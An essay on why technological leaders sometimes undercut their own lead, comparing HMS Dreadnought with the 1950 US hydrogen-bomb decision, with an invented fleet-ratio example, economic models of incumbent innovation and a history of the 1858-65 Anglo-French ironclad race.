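# When technological leaders undercut their own lead: HMS Dreadnought and the hydrogen bomb

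## The two decisions in brief

In October 1905 Britain, which had the world's largest navy, began to build HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship faster and more heavily gunned than any other afloat, including Britain's own. In January 1950 the United States decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, which its own experts expected to be hundreds of times more powerful than the atomic bomb. It already had a substantial stock of atomic bombs, and its rival had only just tested its first. Both countries led in an existing class of weapon and chose to develop a new one.

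### Counting battleships

Around 1900, governments measured naval strength mainly by counting battleships. A battleship carried thick steel armour over its engines, magazines and main guns, and only the heaviest naval guns could pierce it, which in practice meant the guns of another battleship. A navy without battleships could raid and harass, but it could not hold a stretch of sea against a navy that had them. Britain depended on holding the sea more than most countries did. The Churchill Archives Centre credits the navy with allowing Britain to build an overseas empire and trade safely worldwide in the century after Trafalgar. The historian Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, compares the big battleships to intercontinental missiles, because people counted them as a measure of national power much as they later counted nuclear warheads. A navy's largest warships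 are called capital ships, which before 1914 meant battleships and, later, the faster and more lightly armoured battlecruisers.

In 1889 Parliament passed the Naval Defence Act, which paid for ten new battleships and formally adopted the two-power standard, a rule that the British battle fleet should at least equal the next two navies combined, then the French and the Russian. The margin it required was never quite fixed. In Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies*, part of the official record of Parliament, the minister responsible for the navy, Lord George Hamilton, gives the aim as equality in "fighting power" with any two foreign navies by 1894. In Hansard's *HC Deb 12 November 1908 vol 196 c560* (1908), the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, accepts a stricter definition, 10 per cent more capital ships than the next two powers together. If those two powers had 20 and 15 capital ships, Hamilton's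 version would call for roughly 35 British ones and Asquith's for 39.

A rule of this sort works best when battleships are much alike, as they mostly were in the 1890s. Navies from Germany to Japan followed the pattern of the British *Majestic* class of 1895. Such a ship had four heavy guns, usually with a 12-inch bore, in two turrets, one at each end. Along its sides it carried lighter, quicker-firing guns, typically 6-inch. Piston steam engines drove it at 16 to 18 knots (about 18 to 21 miles per hour). The heavy guns were meant to pierce armour, but they fired slowly and at first not very accurately. The lighter guns could wreck the unarmoured parts of an enemy battleship and drive off small craft. Sailors at the time called these ships battleships, and the name pre-dreadnought came only after the *Dreadnought* had replaced them.

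### What was new about the Dreadnought

By the early 1900s, improvements in gunnery had made it a nuisance for a ship to carry guns of several sizes. Crews were learning to fight at 6,000 yards and beyond, where a gunner had to fire, watch for the splashes and correct his aim. When guns of several sizes fired at once, he could not be sure which splashes came from which gun. Torpedoes were also gaining range, which gave captains good reason to avoid the short distances at which light guns were most effective. Both problems were reasons to build a ship with many heavy guns of a single size. The Italian naval engineer Vittorio Cuniberti published a proposal for one with twelve 12-inch guns in 1903, and the British, Japanese and American navies had all recognised the difficulty with mixed guns before 1905.

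Britain's last pre-dreadnoughts, the two ships of the *Lord Nelson* class, moved partway toward an all-big-gun armament. They kept the usual four 12-inch guns but replaced the 6-inch battery with ten 9.2-inch guns. The *Dreadnought* dropped the intermediate guns altogether, carrying only its main guns and small ones for use against torpedo boats.

| | *Lord Nelson* class | *Dreadnought* |
|---|---|---|
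| Keel laid | May 1905 | October 1905 |
| Entered service | 1908 | December 1906 |
| Displacement (normal load) | 15,358 long tons | 18,120 long tons |
| 12-inch guns | 4 | 10 |
| 9.2-inch guns | 10 | none |
| Engines | pistons | turbines |
| Designed speed | 18 knots | 21 knots |
| Cost | about £1.65 million each | £1.67 to £1.79 million |

The turret layout let eight of the ten heavy guns fire to the same side, compared with four on an older battleship. The engines mattered nearly as much. The *Dreadnought* was the first battleship with turbines, in which steam spins a bladed rotor instead of pushing pistons up and down. Piston engines needed long spells of maintenance in port and risked breaking down if run at full speed for long, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, whereas the *Dreadnought* could sustain almost 21 knots. A fleet that is three knots faster than its enemy can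 catch it when it retreats, or decline battle when it is too strong.

All this added little to the cost. Published figures for the *Dreadnought* differ by more than £100,000, but they range from only about 1 per cent to about 8 per cent above the price of a *Lord Nelson*.

### Fisher and the building of the ship

Admiral Sir John Fisher, the man behind the ship, became First Sea Lord, the navy's most senior officer, in October 1904. His political superior, the First Lord of the Admiralty, was the Earl of Selborne, who wanted to spend less. According to the naval-history site Navy General Board, Selborne treated a two-year programme of five battleships and eight armoured cruisers as a ceiling. Fisher had been sketching battleships with a uniform heavy armament for several years, with help from an informal circle of younger officers and engineers. Once in office, he got the Board of Admiralty,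 which ran the navy, to agree that the next battleship would have 12-inch guns and a speed of at least 21 knots.

In January 1905 Fisher convened a Committee on Designs to work out the rest. He picked its members and presided over it, and it could not reopen what the Board had already settled. The committee decided how to arrange the turrets, and on 18 January it chose turbines, which saved 1,100 tons. It reported in March. Because the design was experimental, the Admiralty held back orders for further battleships of the type until this one had completed its trials.

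Portsmouth dockyard, reputedly the fastest builder in the world, began stockpiling material and making parts for the *Dreadnought* in May 1905, before the official start. It laid the keel on 2 October, and King Edward VII launched the hull on 10 February 1906. Sea trials began in early October, and the ship entered service in December. To build it this quickly, about 3,000 men worked a 69-hour week. The *Dreadnought* also had first call on heavy guns and turrets, which is partly why the two *Lord Nelsons*, begun five months earlier, entered service well over a year later. 1914-1918-online dates the start of the first American ships of this type, the *South Carolina* and the *Michigan*, to December 1906 and their completion to early 1910.

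That year's budget paid for three battlecruisers as well as the *Dreadnought*, as Sondhaus notes. These were also a new type of ship and also Fisher's idea. They carried guns of battleship size but fewer of them, and had thinner armour and more speed, so that they could catch weaker ships and escape stronger ones.

### Fission and fusion

The American decision of 1950 concerned a bomb that would get its energy from atoms in a different way from the fission bombs the United States used in 1945. A fission bomb splits the heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei, and this chain reaction runs through the material in about a millionth of a second. A bomb's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a million tons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's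 *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014) gives the yield of the Hiroshima bomb as about 13 kilotons.

Fusion joins light nuclei, as happens in the sun. Because the nuclei repel one another, they combine in quantity only at enormous temperatures, which nobody could produce on earth before the fission bomb. The centre of an exploding fission bomb is hotter than 100 million degrees. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested using such an explosion to start a fusion reaction, and a small group under Edward Teller worked on the idea at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, while almost everyone else there worked on fission.

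A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, has an atomic (fission) bomb inside it to ignite its fuel. In the memorandum that Lilienthal forwarded to President Truman (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*), the fission bomb is the "match" and the fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that makes up about one part in 5,000 of the ordinary gas and is fairly cheap to separate. Deuterium is hard to ignite, so the scientists who advised the government thought the bomb would almost certainly also need some tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily and could then ignite the deuterium.

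Once the deuterium was burning, adding more would make a bigger explosion, limited only by what an aircraft or a ship could carry. In 1949 the proposed bomb was called the Super, and it was estimated to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, or 1.3 to 13 megatons if the Hiroshima yield is taken as 13 kilotons. The area destroyed would be only 20 to 100 times as large, because the radius of a blast increases with about the cube root of its energy.

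Nobody yet had a working design for a hydrogen bomb. The advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October 1949 that "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years (Oppenheimer, 1949, *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*). They also warned that only a full test would settle whether a given design was sound. The first such test, in November 1952, yielded about 10 megatons.

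### From the Soviet test to Truman's announcement

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the White House announced it on 23 September. Many of the physicists who had built the American bomb had thought a Soviet one was at least five years away. Within weeks, Edward Teller and others were pressing for the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super.

The question went first to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed and produced American nuclear weapons. Its five commissioners were David Lilienthal (chairman), Sumner Pike, Henry Smyth, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss. For technical advice it relied on the General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine scientists and technical leaders chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. The members included Fermi, the physicist I. I. Rabi and the president of Harvard, James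 Conant.

The GAC met on 29 and 30 October with eight members present, because the chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. All eight advised against an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon without conditions, while Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge against it.

The commissioners split in the memorandum they sent to the president in November. Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth recommended against developing the Super "at this time". Dean and Strauss wanted a secret approach to Moscow about arms control, followed by development if that failed and the military agreed. The commissioners also warned that Congress was about to take the matter up, because Senator Brien McMahon planned to convene his atomic energy committee within weeks.

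The Joint Chiefs of Staff provided the military advice. Under the defense secretary, Louis Johnson, they were General Omar Bradley as chairman, General Lawton Collins for the army, Admiral Forrest Sherman for the navy and General Hoyt Vandenberg for the air force (Condit, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*). On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told Johnson that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a thermonuclear weapon if the United States did not. Two days later Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, urged the president to go ahead at the highest priority, arguing that the country should not unilaterally give up a weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have.

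Truman turned to a special committee of Johnson, Lilienthal and the secretary of state, Dean Acheson. At its last meeting, on 31 January 1950, Lilienthal still had doubts but went along with a recommendation that Acheson had drafted. That day Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, announced that he had directed the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. His written order to Lilienthal was narrower than the announcement suggested. Truman (1950), in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, told the AEC to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left it to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Defense Department. He approved an all-out programme on 10 March.

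A common explanation for both decisions is that a rival would soon have the new weapon whatever the leader did, so the leader was better off building it first than falling behind, even if that made its existing ships or bombs less valuable. Historians dispute this account of the *Dreadnought*, and some deny that fear of other navies drove the decision.

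## The argument for moving first, and what it assumes

A leader undercuts its own lead when it introduces something that devalues an asset behind that lead, such as a fleet, a stockpile of bombs or a profitable product. Because the leader has more of the asset than anyone else, it also loses the most when the asset's value falls.

A country can lead in stock, meaning what it already has, such as finished ships, or in capacity, meaning how fast it can build the next thing. Capacity depends on shipyards, laboratories, skilled workers and money. The two leads tend to go together, because a country with large shipyards usually ends up with a large fleet, but one can be much larger than the other. A navy might own twice as many ships as its rival but build only a third more each year. If a new type of ship made the old ones useless, that navy's lead would shrink from 2:1 to 4:3. Some new weapons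 would also reduce the lead in capacity, because they need factories or skills that the leader lacks.

Reacting to a rival differs from undercutting one's own lead, because once a rival has put the new weapon into service, the leader's old stock has already lost its value and copying the weapon does no further damage. A leader can also lose its place without choosing to, when a rival builds faster or invents something while the leader carries on as before. Ordinary replacement is harder to distinguish from undercutting one's own lead. Every navy retires worn-out ships and builds somewhat better ones, and each new ship makes the older ones slightly less valuable. But the older ships still count toward a navy's strength, so the navy with the most of them stays ahead. The difference is one of degree, and people can disagree about how to classify a given ship.

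A disruptive weapon also does not always hurt the country that builds it. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. If the United States had completed it, the programme might have greatly devalued the Soviet nuclear force. American missiles would have kept their value, at least until the Soviet Union built its own defences.

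### Five premises

The usual argument for undercutting one's own lead, that a rival would soon do the damage anyway, rests on five premises:

1. The new thing is feasible.
2. A rival would have it soon, even if the leader did nothing.
3. Being second would do the leader lasting harm.
4. Moving first does not help or provoke rivals so much that it cancels the gain.
5. No agreement could stop both sides from building it.

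This argument covers only rivalry, and a leader may have other reasons to innovate, such as saving money. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defines an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears, but points out that states also arm for reasons other than rivalry. The United States Navy grew in the 1880s and 1890s, apparently without regard to what any other power was doing. So having a rival does not by itself show that a leader acted because of that rival.

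The best evidence on whether a weapon is feasible comes from trials, prototypes and engineers' estimates from the time. Feasibility was much less certain for the hydrogen bomb, which still had no working design in 1949, than for the *Dreadnought*, which carried more of the heavy guns that battleships already had. If a weapon turns out to be impossible, a leader that tried to build it has wasted its money, but it was also never in danger of a rival building it.

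Judging whether a rival would soon have had the weapon requires knowing what it was designing, ordering and able to build before it learned of the leader's plans. What it built afterwards is weaker evidence, since it may have been copying. "Soon" can sensibly be measured against the leader's response time, which is how long the leader would need to match a rival's new weapon after learning of it. If a leader could catch up in one year and would have a few years' warning, it can wait for the rival to move first.

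Judging the decision also differs from judging the outcome, because leaders act on what they believe about their rivals and can be badly wrong, as many American physicists were about the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races for a powerful and dangerous military technology in which information about capabilities may be unknown, private or public. States in the model trade safety against performance, and a disaster would harm all of them. The five premises concern only who is ahead and leave out that danger, so someone could accept all five and still think the weapon too dangerous to build.

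Being second for a while might do no harm, depending on how long the leader would be behind, how well its old weapons could counter the new one, and what the rival could do with its advantage in the meantime. Records of building times and factory output help estimate how long the gap would last. The rival's likely conduct during that time is much harder to establish, because it depends on intentions that the rival itself may not have settled.

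Through the demonstration effect, a leader can help its rivals merely by showing that something works, since they no longer risk spending years on a dead end. Details also tend to get out. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) observes that using information productively is bound to reveal at least part of it, and that people who change jobs carry it with them. A government can hide a bomb design more easily than the number of turrets on a battleship.

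Moving first can provoke a rival to spend more. In the model of weapons research in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1998), countries devote more resources to research when they are technologically level, and both leader and follower tend to try harder as the follower catches up. A leader that erases its lead in existing weapons may bring the two sides closer to level and give its rival a reason to spend. Evidence of this would be a change in the rival's designs or spending soon after the leader's move, preferably with a document that gives the reason.

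Judging whether an agreement was possible means asking whether anyone proposed one, whether each side could have checked on the other, and how far a cheat could have got before anyone noticed. Such agreements were possible in some circumstances. Huntington listed thirteen arms races since 1840, and the Federation of American Scientists, in notes to its 1987 reprint of Huntington, recorded three, all naval, that ended through arms control. Argentina and Chile ended theirs in 1902 with what the Federation called the world's first naval arms control agreement, and the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 ended American rivalries with Japan and Britain.

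### A worked example with two fleets

Some invented numbers show how much depends on each premise. Suppose the leader has 40 ships of the old type and builds 4 a year, while its rival has 20 and builds 3. The leader is ahead 2 to 1 in stock and 4 to 3 in capacity. Then someone designs a new type of ship that takes the same time and money to build, and once it exists the old ships count for nothing. After a navy starts building the new type, it builds nothing else. The table gives the ratio of the leader's ships to its rival's. The last column assumes an old ship is still worth half a new one.

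| Who builds the new type | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 5 years, old ships worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.71 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Leader at once, rival two years later | 2.22 | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| Both at once | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| Rival after two years, leader after three | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.55 |
| The same, but the leader doubles its output when it starts | 1.78 | 2.33 | 1.91 |

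If nobody innovates, the fleets grow to 60 and 35 ships in five years and to 80 and 50 in ten. The leader's relative advantage still shrinks, because the rival's fleet grows by a larger percentage each year. Over time, the ratio of the fleets would approach 1.33, the ratio of the two building rates.

When the leader moves first, it has 20 new ships after five years and the rival has 9, a ratio of 2.22, compared with 1.71 if neither side had innovated. This gain depends on the two-year head start. To be better off than if neither side had innovated, the leader needs a head start of about 1.1 years for the gain to last five years, and about 1.7 years for it to last ten. With a two-year head start, the gain is gone by year fifteen, and after that the leader is worse off than if both navies had gone on building old ships. So if the rival would never have built the new type on its own, moving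 first gives the leader a bigger advantage that fades faster than the one it already had.

If the rival follows immediately, perhaps because the leader's example removed its doubts, the ratio is 1.33, the same as when both start at once. The leader's move can also reduce its advantage by provoking the rival to build faster. If the rival still starts two years late but builds 5 ships a year instead of 3, the ratio after five years is again 1.33, and after ten years the fleets are equal at 40 ships each.

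If the rival goes first, it has 9 new ships after five years and the leader has 8. The leader is behind from year two to year six, never by more than three ships, and then pulls ahead again. Whether this does lasting harm depends on what the rival does in those four years and on how quickly the leader responds. These figures assume a response time of one year. If the leader takes two years, it has 4 ships to the rival's 9 after five years and only draws level in year ten.

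Spare capacity changes this more than anything else. A leader that doubles its output to 8 ships a year passes its rival about seven months after it starts building, and by year five it is slightly better off than if nobody had innovated. On these numbers, doubling output makes waiting much safer but still not better than moving first, because a leader that moved first could also have doubled its output and had an even larger fleet.

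In practice a leader would not know whether its rival was going to start. Suppose that moving first would make the rival follow at once. After five years, moving first then gives a ratio of 1.33, while waiting gives 1.71 if the rival holds back and 0.89 if it starts after two years and the leader's output stays the same. Moving first gives the higher average ratio only if the chance that the rival would have started anyway exceeds about 46 per cent, or about 62 per cent when judged after ten years. But if the leader expects to keep its two-year head start, moving first gives the higher ratio at both dates whatever the rival had planned. The assumption about the rival's timing therefore matters most when the demonstration effect is strong.

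These results depend heavily on the assumption that old ships count for nothing. If an old ship is worth half a new one, the leader stays well ahead after five years even when the rival moves first, and the best and worst results at unchanged output move closer together, from 2.22 and 0.89 to 1.82 and 1.55. Even if an old ship were worth only an eighth of a new one, the leader would not fall behind at any point.

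Ships may not add up in this way. A faster ship with longer-ranged guns might be able to avoid or pick off any number of older ones, in which case the right value for an old ship would be close to zero. But the old ships might also do useful work elsewhere or fight alongside the new ones, so anyone who says that a new type made an existing fleet worthless has to show that the old ships could do neither.

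### Incumbents and new inventions

Economists have studied much the same choice in firms. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of that work, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research and the profit it would earn if it did not. For a firm that already dominates its market, that incentive depends a good deal on whether it would keep its present profits without investing or lose them to a rival.

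Arrow considered a monopolist that can keep its existing profits. Suppose it earns £4 million a year and would earn £10 million with a cheaper way of making its product. It gains only £6 million by innovating, because the new profits replace the old ones. An outside inventor who could collect the same £10 million from a competitive industry would gain all of it, having no existing profits to lose. If P is the monopolist's profit before the invention and P′ its profit afterwards, the monopolist's incentive is P′ − P and the outsider's is P′. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

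That comparison assumes what Arrow called a drastic invention, an improvement large enough that the inventor can ignore competition from the old method. He showed that the monopolist also has the weaker incentive when the improvement is smaller. If the unit cost falls from c to c′, the outsider can charge a royalty of c − c′ on every unit a competitive industry sells. The monopolist gains less than c − c′ on each unit of its own output, and it sells fewer units than a competitive industry because it keeps prices high. The difference between the two incentives grows with the size of the invention but never exceeds P, the profit the monopolist already had.

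Arrow's result holds only if nobody but the monopolist can invent within the monopolised market. He said that a firm with a temporary monopoly, which newcomers could break with their own innovations, belonged closer to the competitive case. His monopolist therefore resembles a leading navy with no rival close to building the new ship. The result is also less certain for new products than for cheaper production methods. As Gilbert explains, a monopolist can sometimes sell the old and new products to different customers and earn more than a newcomer selling only the new one. When the new product makes the old one obsolete, the monopolist can't do this, and the replacement effect leaves it with less to gain than a newcomer.

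In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery let a newcomer compete for the invention, treating research as an auction in which the firm that spends most is certain to win the patent. Suppose again that the incumbent would earn £10 million a year with the patent. If the newcomer wins an invention that is not drastic, the two firms compete, and the newcomer might earn £7 million and the incumbent £1 million. Together they earn less than a monopolist would, because competition brings prices down. The newcomer would pay up to £7 million a year for the patent, and the incumbent up to £9 million to keep its monopoly, so the incumbent wins. Vickers (1985) points out in *Patent Races and Market Structure* that the incumbent may not even want to use the invention afterwards. If the invention is drastic, the newcomer would take the whole £10 million and leave the incumbent nothing, so both would bid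 the same amount.

This is the closest thing in economics to the argument for moving first, but it holds only under strong conditions. Spending must make success nearly certain, the patent must keep everyone else out, and there must be no other way into the market. If either of two patents would let the newcomer in, the incumbent would have to pay £7 million for each, or £14 million in total, to protect £9 million. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, added that the result depends on firms being unable to transfer patents later. If they can make a deal, the firm that is better at research always wins the race, and pre-emptive patenting never happens. Vickers thought this mattered less than it seemed, because an incumbent is often at least as good at research as its challenger and competition law would probably block the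 deal.

The model requires an exclusive right, which is the biggest obstacle to applying it to weapons. A navy that builds a new kind of battleship has no patent to stop other navies from building one. Gilbert notes that without exclusive rights, anyone can make the discovery independently and use it, and the first inventor benefits mainly from whatever head start secrecy allows. A leading state that moves first therefore gains a temporary lead, something like the two years in the fleet example, and should judge the move by what that lead is worth.

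Jennifer Reinganum replied to Gilbert and Newbery in 1983 with a model in which spending more on research makes success likelier but never certain. Suppose the incumbent finds the invention at an average rate of x per year and the challenger at a rate of y. In the form that Vickers gives, each firm chooses its rate to make these values as large as possible:

- incumbent: (π + xV − c(x)) / (x + y + r)
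- challenger: (yV − c(y)) / (x + y + r)

Here V is the value of winning a drastic invention, c is the yearly cost of research at the chosen rate, r is the interest rate, and π is the profit the incumbent earns until somebody makes the invention. The two expressions differ only in π. By doing slightly less research, the incumbent lowers its chance of winning but can expect to earn π for longer. The challenger has no such profit to prolong, so it spends more on research and has a better than even chance of winning.

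Reinganum's result holds for drastic inventions and for some that are nearly drastic. It can reverse when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, and Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent then invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate. A ship that makes all earlier ships worthless is a drastic invention, so the leader has a reason to delay it. The fleet example leaves out this reason to wait. A leader that waits has 48 ships to its rival's 26 when the rival starts, so it has kept something close to its old superiority for two years. A table of results after five and ten years leaves out that benefit.

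Some evidence suggests that the replacement effect is large in practice. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) estimated a model of competition among hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to pre-empt newcomers and a substantial cost advantage over them. Even so, their reluctance to take sales from their own older products could explain at least 57 per cent of the gap in innovation between them and the newcomers. A fleet does not bring in yearly income as those products did, but it does deter enemies and protect trade for as long as it remains effective.

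Vickers thought that Reinganum had found a real effect but had made too much of uncertainty. The order in which the firms commit also matters. In Reinganum's model they choose at the same time, whereas Gilbert and Newbery's auction has the same outcome as a game in which the incumbent commits first. Gilbert and Newbery later produced an example with no uncertainty and simultaneous choices in which the challenger was more likely to win. If the challenger has to commit first, and the incumbent has more to gain from winning, the challenger does not bid because it knows the incumbent would outbid it. The incumbent then wins for almost nothing. Vickers found such a large advantage from going second awkward in a model of a race, and blamed the assumption that each firm makes only one decision.

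In models where firms can respond to each other during the race, a leader has a different reason to be patient. Gilbert compares these models to a sailing race, in which the boat in front does not need more sail as long as it can keep the others from passing. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions even a tiny head start makes rivals give up, unless a trailing firm can leapfrog the leader. Leapfrogging is easier when discovery depends partly on luck, and in some models the follower works harder while the leader relies on what it has already learned. A leader that waits, as Britain generally did before 1905, therefore has to notice a rival's progress in time and be able to overtake that rival.

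## Waiting and outbuilding: Britain's policy before 1905

For much of the nineteenth century, Britain let other navies take the risk of trying new kinds of warship, then used its larger shipyards and better credit to overtake them. Breemer (2011), in *The Great Race*, calls this the British government's golden rule "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate". France began testing naval guns that fired explosive shells in 1824 and introduced them throughout its fleet in 1837. Britain adopted them in 1839. In 1850 France launched the *Napoléon*, the first battleship designed from the start to run mainly on steam, and Britain hurried to finish one of its own. But the Royal Navy took up the screw propeller early, and in 1846 became the first navy to fit steam engines and screws to existing battleships.

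### Sir Baldwin Walker's reasoning

Sir Baldwin Walker was Surveyor of the Navy, the officer responsible for designing and building its ships. In 1858 France was building the *Gloire*, a wooden steamship covered with iron plates thick enough to keep out shot. In his response, quoted by Breemer, Walker recalled that he had often advised against important changes in warship design. He argued that Britain, "possessing as she does so large a navy", had no interest in a change that might force it to build a new class of expensive ships. But once a foreign power had adopted formidable ships of a new kind, matching them was a matter "not only of expediency, but of absolute necessity". Walker concluded that France had now done this, so Britain had to build armoured ships "without a moment's delay".

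Walker's reason for holding back resembles Arrow's replacement effect, but he had also doubted that armoured ships would work. He first played down the *Gloire* as an experiment because he expected such ships to be unstable in heavy seas and their armour to be defeated by better guns. This makes it hard to tell how much of Britain's delay was strategy and how much was disbelief. The naval historian Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that Britain "deliberately" let France go first because British shipbuilding was far superior and could outbuild the French if necessary. His best evidence is that by March 1858, when France ordered the *Gloire*, the British had already designed a wooden-hulled armoured frigate and chosen not to build it.

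In *Building a Warrior*, McTavish describes the navy's wider change from wood and sail to iron and steam as "neither inevitable nor deliberately planned". That is compatible with a decision to let France build the first ship, which Britain could make without knowing what it would build in reply. The Admiralty spent the next few years changing its mind about hulls, size and armour.

### The ironclad race, 1858–65

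During the Crimean War, France and Britain both built armoured floating batteries, slow vessels for bombarding forts. In October 1855 three French batteries attacked a Russian fort at Kinburn on the Black Sea, and their four-inch plates withstood many hits. The next step was a seagoing armoured ship, or ironclad. France ordered three in March 1858, including the *Gloire*, and a fourth in September. The French called them frigates because they had a single covered gun deck, but they were as heavily built as battleships.

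Britain was at first more worried about wooden steam battleships. In Hansard's *HC Deb 17 March 1859 vol 153 cc299-304*, Admiral Sir Charles Napier, a member of Parliament, cites the First Lord's count of 33 British ships to 32 French. Britain's lead in the most modern battleships had therefore shrunk to one ship while the *Gloire* was on the slipway. Its real advantage was in shipbuilding capacity. The Admiralty planned to add fifteen ships within the year, and according to Lambert it won this race with a mixture of new and converted ships.

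The Admiralty ordered its first sea-going ironclad, HMS *Warrior*, in May 1859. Its iron hull allowed a longer and faster ship than a wooden one would have. The *Warrior* displaced more than 9,000 tons, compared with about 5,600 for the *Gloire*, and could make 14 knots to the French ship's 13, but armour covered only 56 per cent of its hull. The *Gloire* entered service in August 1860 and the *Warrior* in October 1861. Each took about 29 months from order to completion, so Britain was no quicker than France at building its first ironclad and finished fourteen months later because it had ordered the ship that much later.

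France responded to the *Warrior* by ordering two larger ironclads in June 1859. That month the Duke of Somerset became First Lord of the Admiralty in Lord Palmerston's government. Palmerston suspected that better guns would make armour useless, and Somerset wanted to try the *Warrior* at sea before committing the navy to ironclads. Somerset ordered three more wooden battleships, then agreed in November to order no more. By the end of the year he had ordered a sister ship to the *Warrior* and two smaller, slower ironclads. Hansard records a complaint in Parliament that Britain had gone on building obsolete ships long after other European nations had seen the need for change.

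The *Gloire* performed well in its trials in 1860, and the French navy's chief designer, Dupuy de Lôme, proposed an entire fleet of ironclads. In November France ordered ten more, which Dupuy expected to be ready within 18 months. The British naval attaché in Paris confirmed the order on 9 February 1861. Within days the naval members of the Board of Admiralty warned that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862. They wanted to build ten new iron ships and convert ten old sailing battleships.

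Somerset refused to be rushed. He ordered one large iron ship in April, approved the conversion of five unfinished wooden battleships into ironclads in May and June, and ordered three even larger iron ships in September. The conversions were possible because Britain had kept building wooden battleships. In 1861 nine stood on the slipways with their timber seasoned, and most already had engines. The first conversion, the *Royal Oak*, was complete in May 1863, two years after the order. The first of the ten French ships took more than four years and entered service in February 1865, and the last entered service in October 1867.

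By then the French challenge had faded. In December 1861 Napoleon III's government had stopped raising extra money without consulting the legislature, and Lambert regards this as the effective end of the race. By late 1863 it was also clear that French guns were ineffective against armour, while a new British gun could pierce any armour the French had. Britain ordered no ironclads in 1864.

Lambert concludes that Britain had recovered "undisputed" superiority by 1864 and could have outbuilt France at any time. The completion dates he lists show a race that was closer in numbers. The table counts sea-going ironclads in service and excludes coast-defence vessels and the small ironclads that Lambert lists separately.

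| End of year | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1 | 0 |
| 1861 | 1 | 1 |
| 1862 | 6 | 4 |
| 1863 | 6 | 5 |
| 1864 | 6 | 8 |
| 1865 | 11 | 9 |
| 1866 | 12 | 14 |
| 1867 | 16 | 17 |
| 1868 | 16 | 22 |

At the end of March 1862, around the time the Board had feared, France had four ironclads in service and Britain two. None of the four came from the programme that had caused the alarm. Britain did not have a large numerical lead until 1868, so Lambert's claim about 1864 depends on the better guns and armour of the British ships. His claim about capacity is harder to test, because Britain built several ships slowly once France had slowed down and might have finished them much sooner in an emergency.

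Fuller, in *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country*, is less sure that Britain had much capacity to spare. In 1861 unarmoured steamships filled the royal dockyards, and private firms were struggling with the iron hulls they had already contracted to build. The *Warrior* cost £41.67 a ton, almost a third more than the estimate. Fuller also argues that the Admiralty's preference for huge ocean-going ships left Britain vulnerable for longer, since the immediate threat was in the Channel. Palmerston had similar doubts about the *Warrior*, which he called "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War" in June 1862.

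### Why Britain could afford to wait

Britain learned of the French ships early. Its military attaché, Colonel Claremont, visited the Toulon dockyard while the *Gloire* was under construction and returned with details of its guns and engines. He also watched the French fail to penetrate iron plates with 50-pounder guns at twenty metres. The government later obtained detailed drawings of new French ships. Britain was partly lucky, because a rival planning a surprise attack would have been more secretive. Lambert argues that Napoleon III wanted to use the fleet to pressure Britain into supporting his plans for Europe, so he had no reason to hide it.

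France was also slow to build a fleet of ironclads. For fourteen months it was the only country with a sea-going ironclad in service, but it had only one. Britain used that time to test guns and armour. It waited until 1861 to place its larger orders, and so avoided building a whole fleet to an immature design.

Britain's industry gave it more ways to respond. The country made more than four times as much pig iron as France in 1858, and its commercial shipyards could build iron hulls in large numbers. When those yards ran late, the royal dockyards could convert wooden ships.

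Money mattered as much as shipyards, and France could not sustain a long race. Britain's annual spending on the navy rose from £8.2 million in 1859 to £13.3 million in 1861, and in 1859 the government raised income tax from five pence in the pound to nine. Most of the extra money paid for sailors and for operations outside Europe, and little of it went to ironclads. Lambert estimates that Britain ordered about four ironclads a year for £1 million, in place of wooden ships that would have cost at least £600,000.

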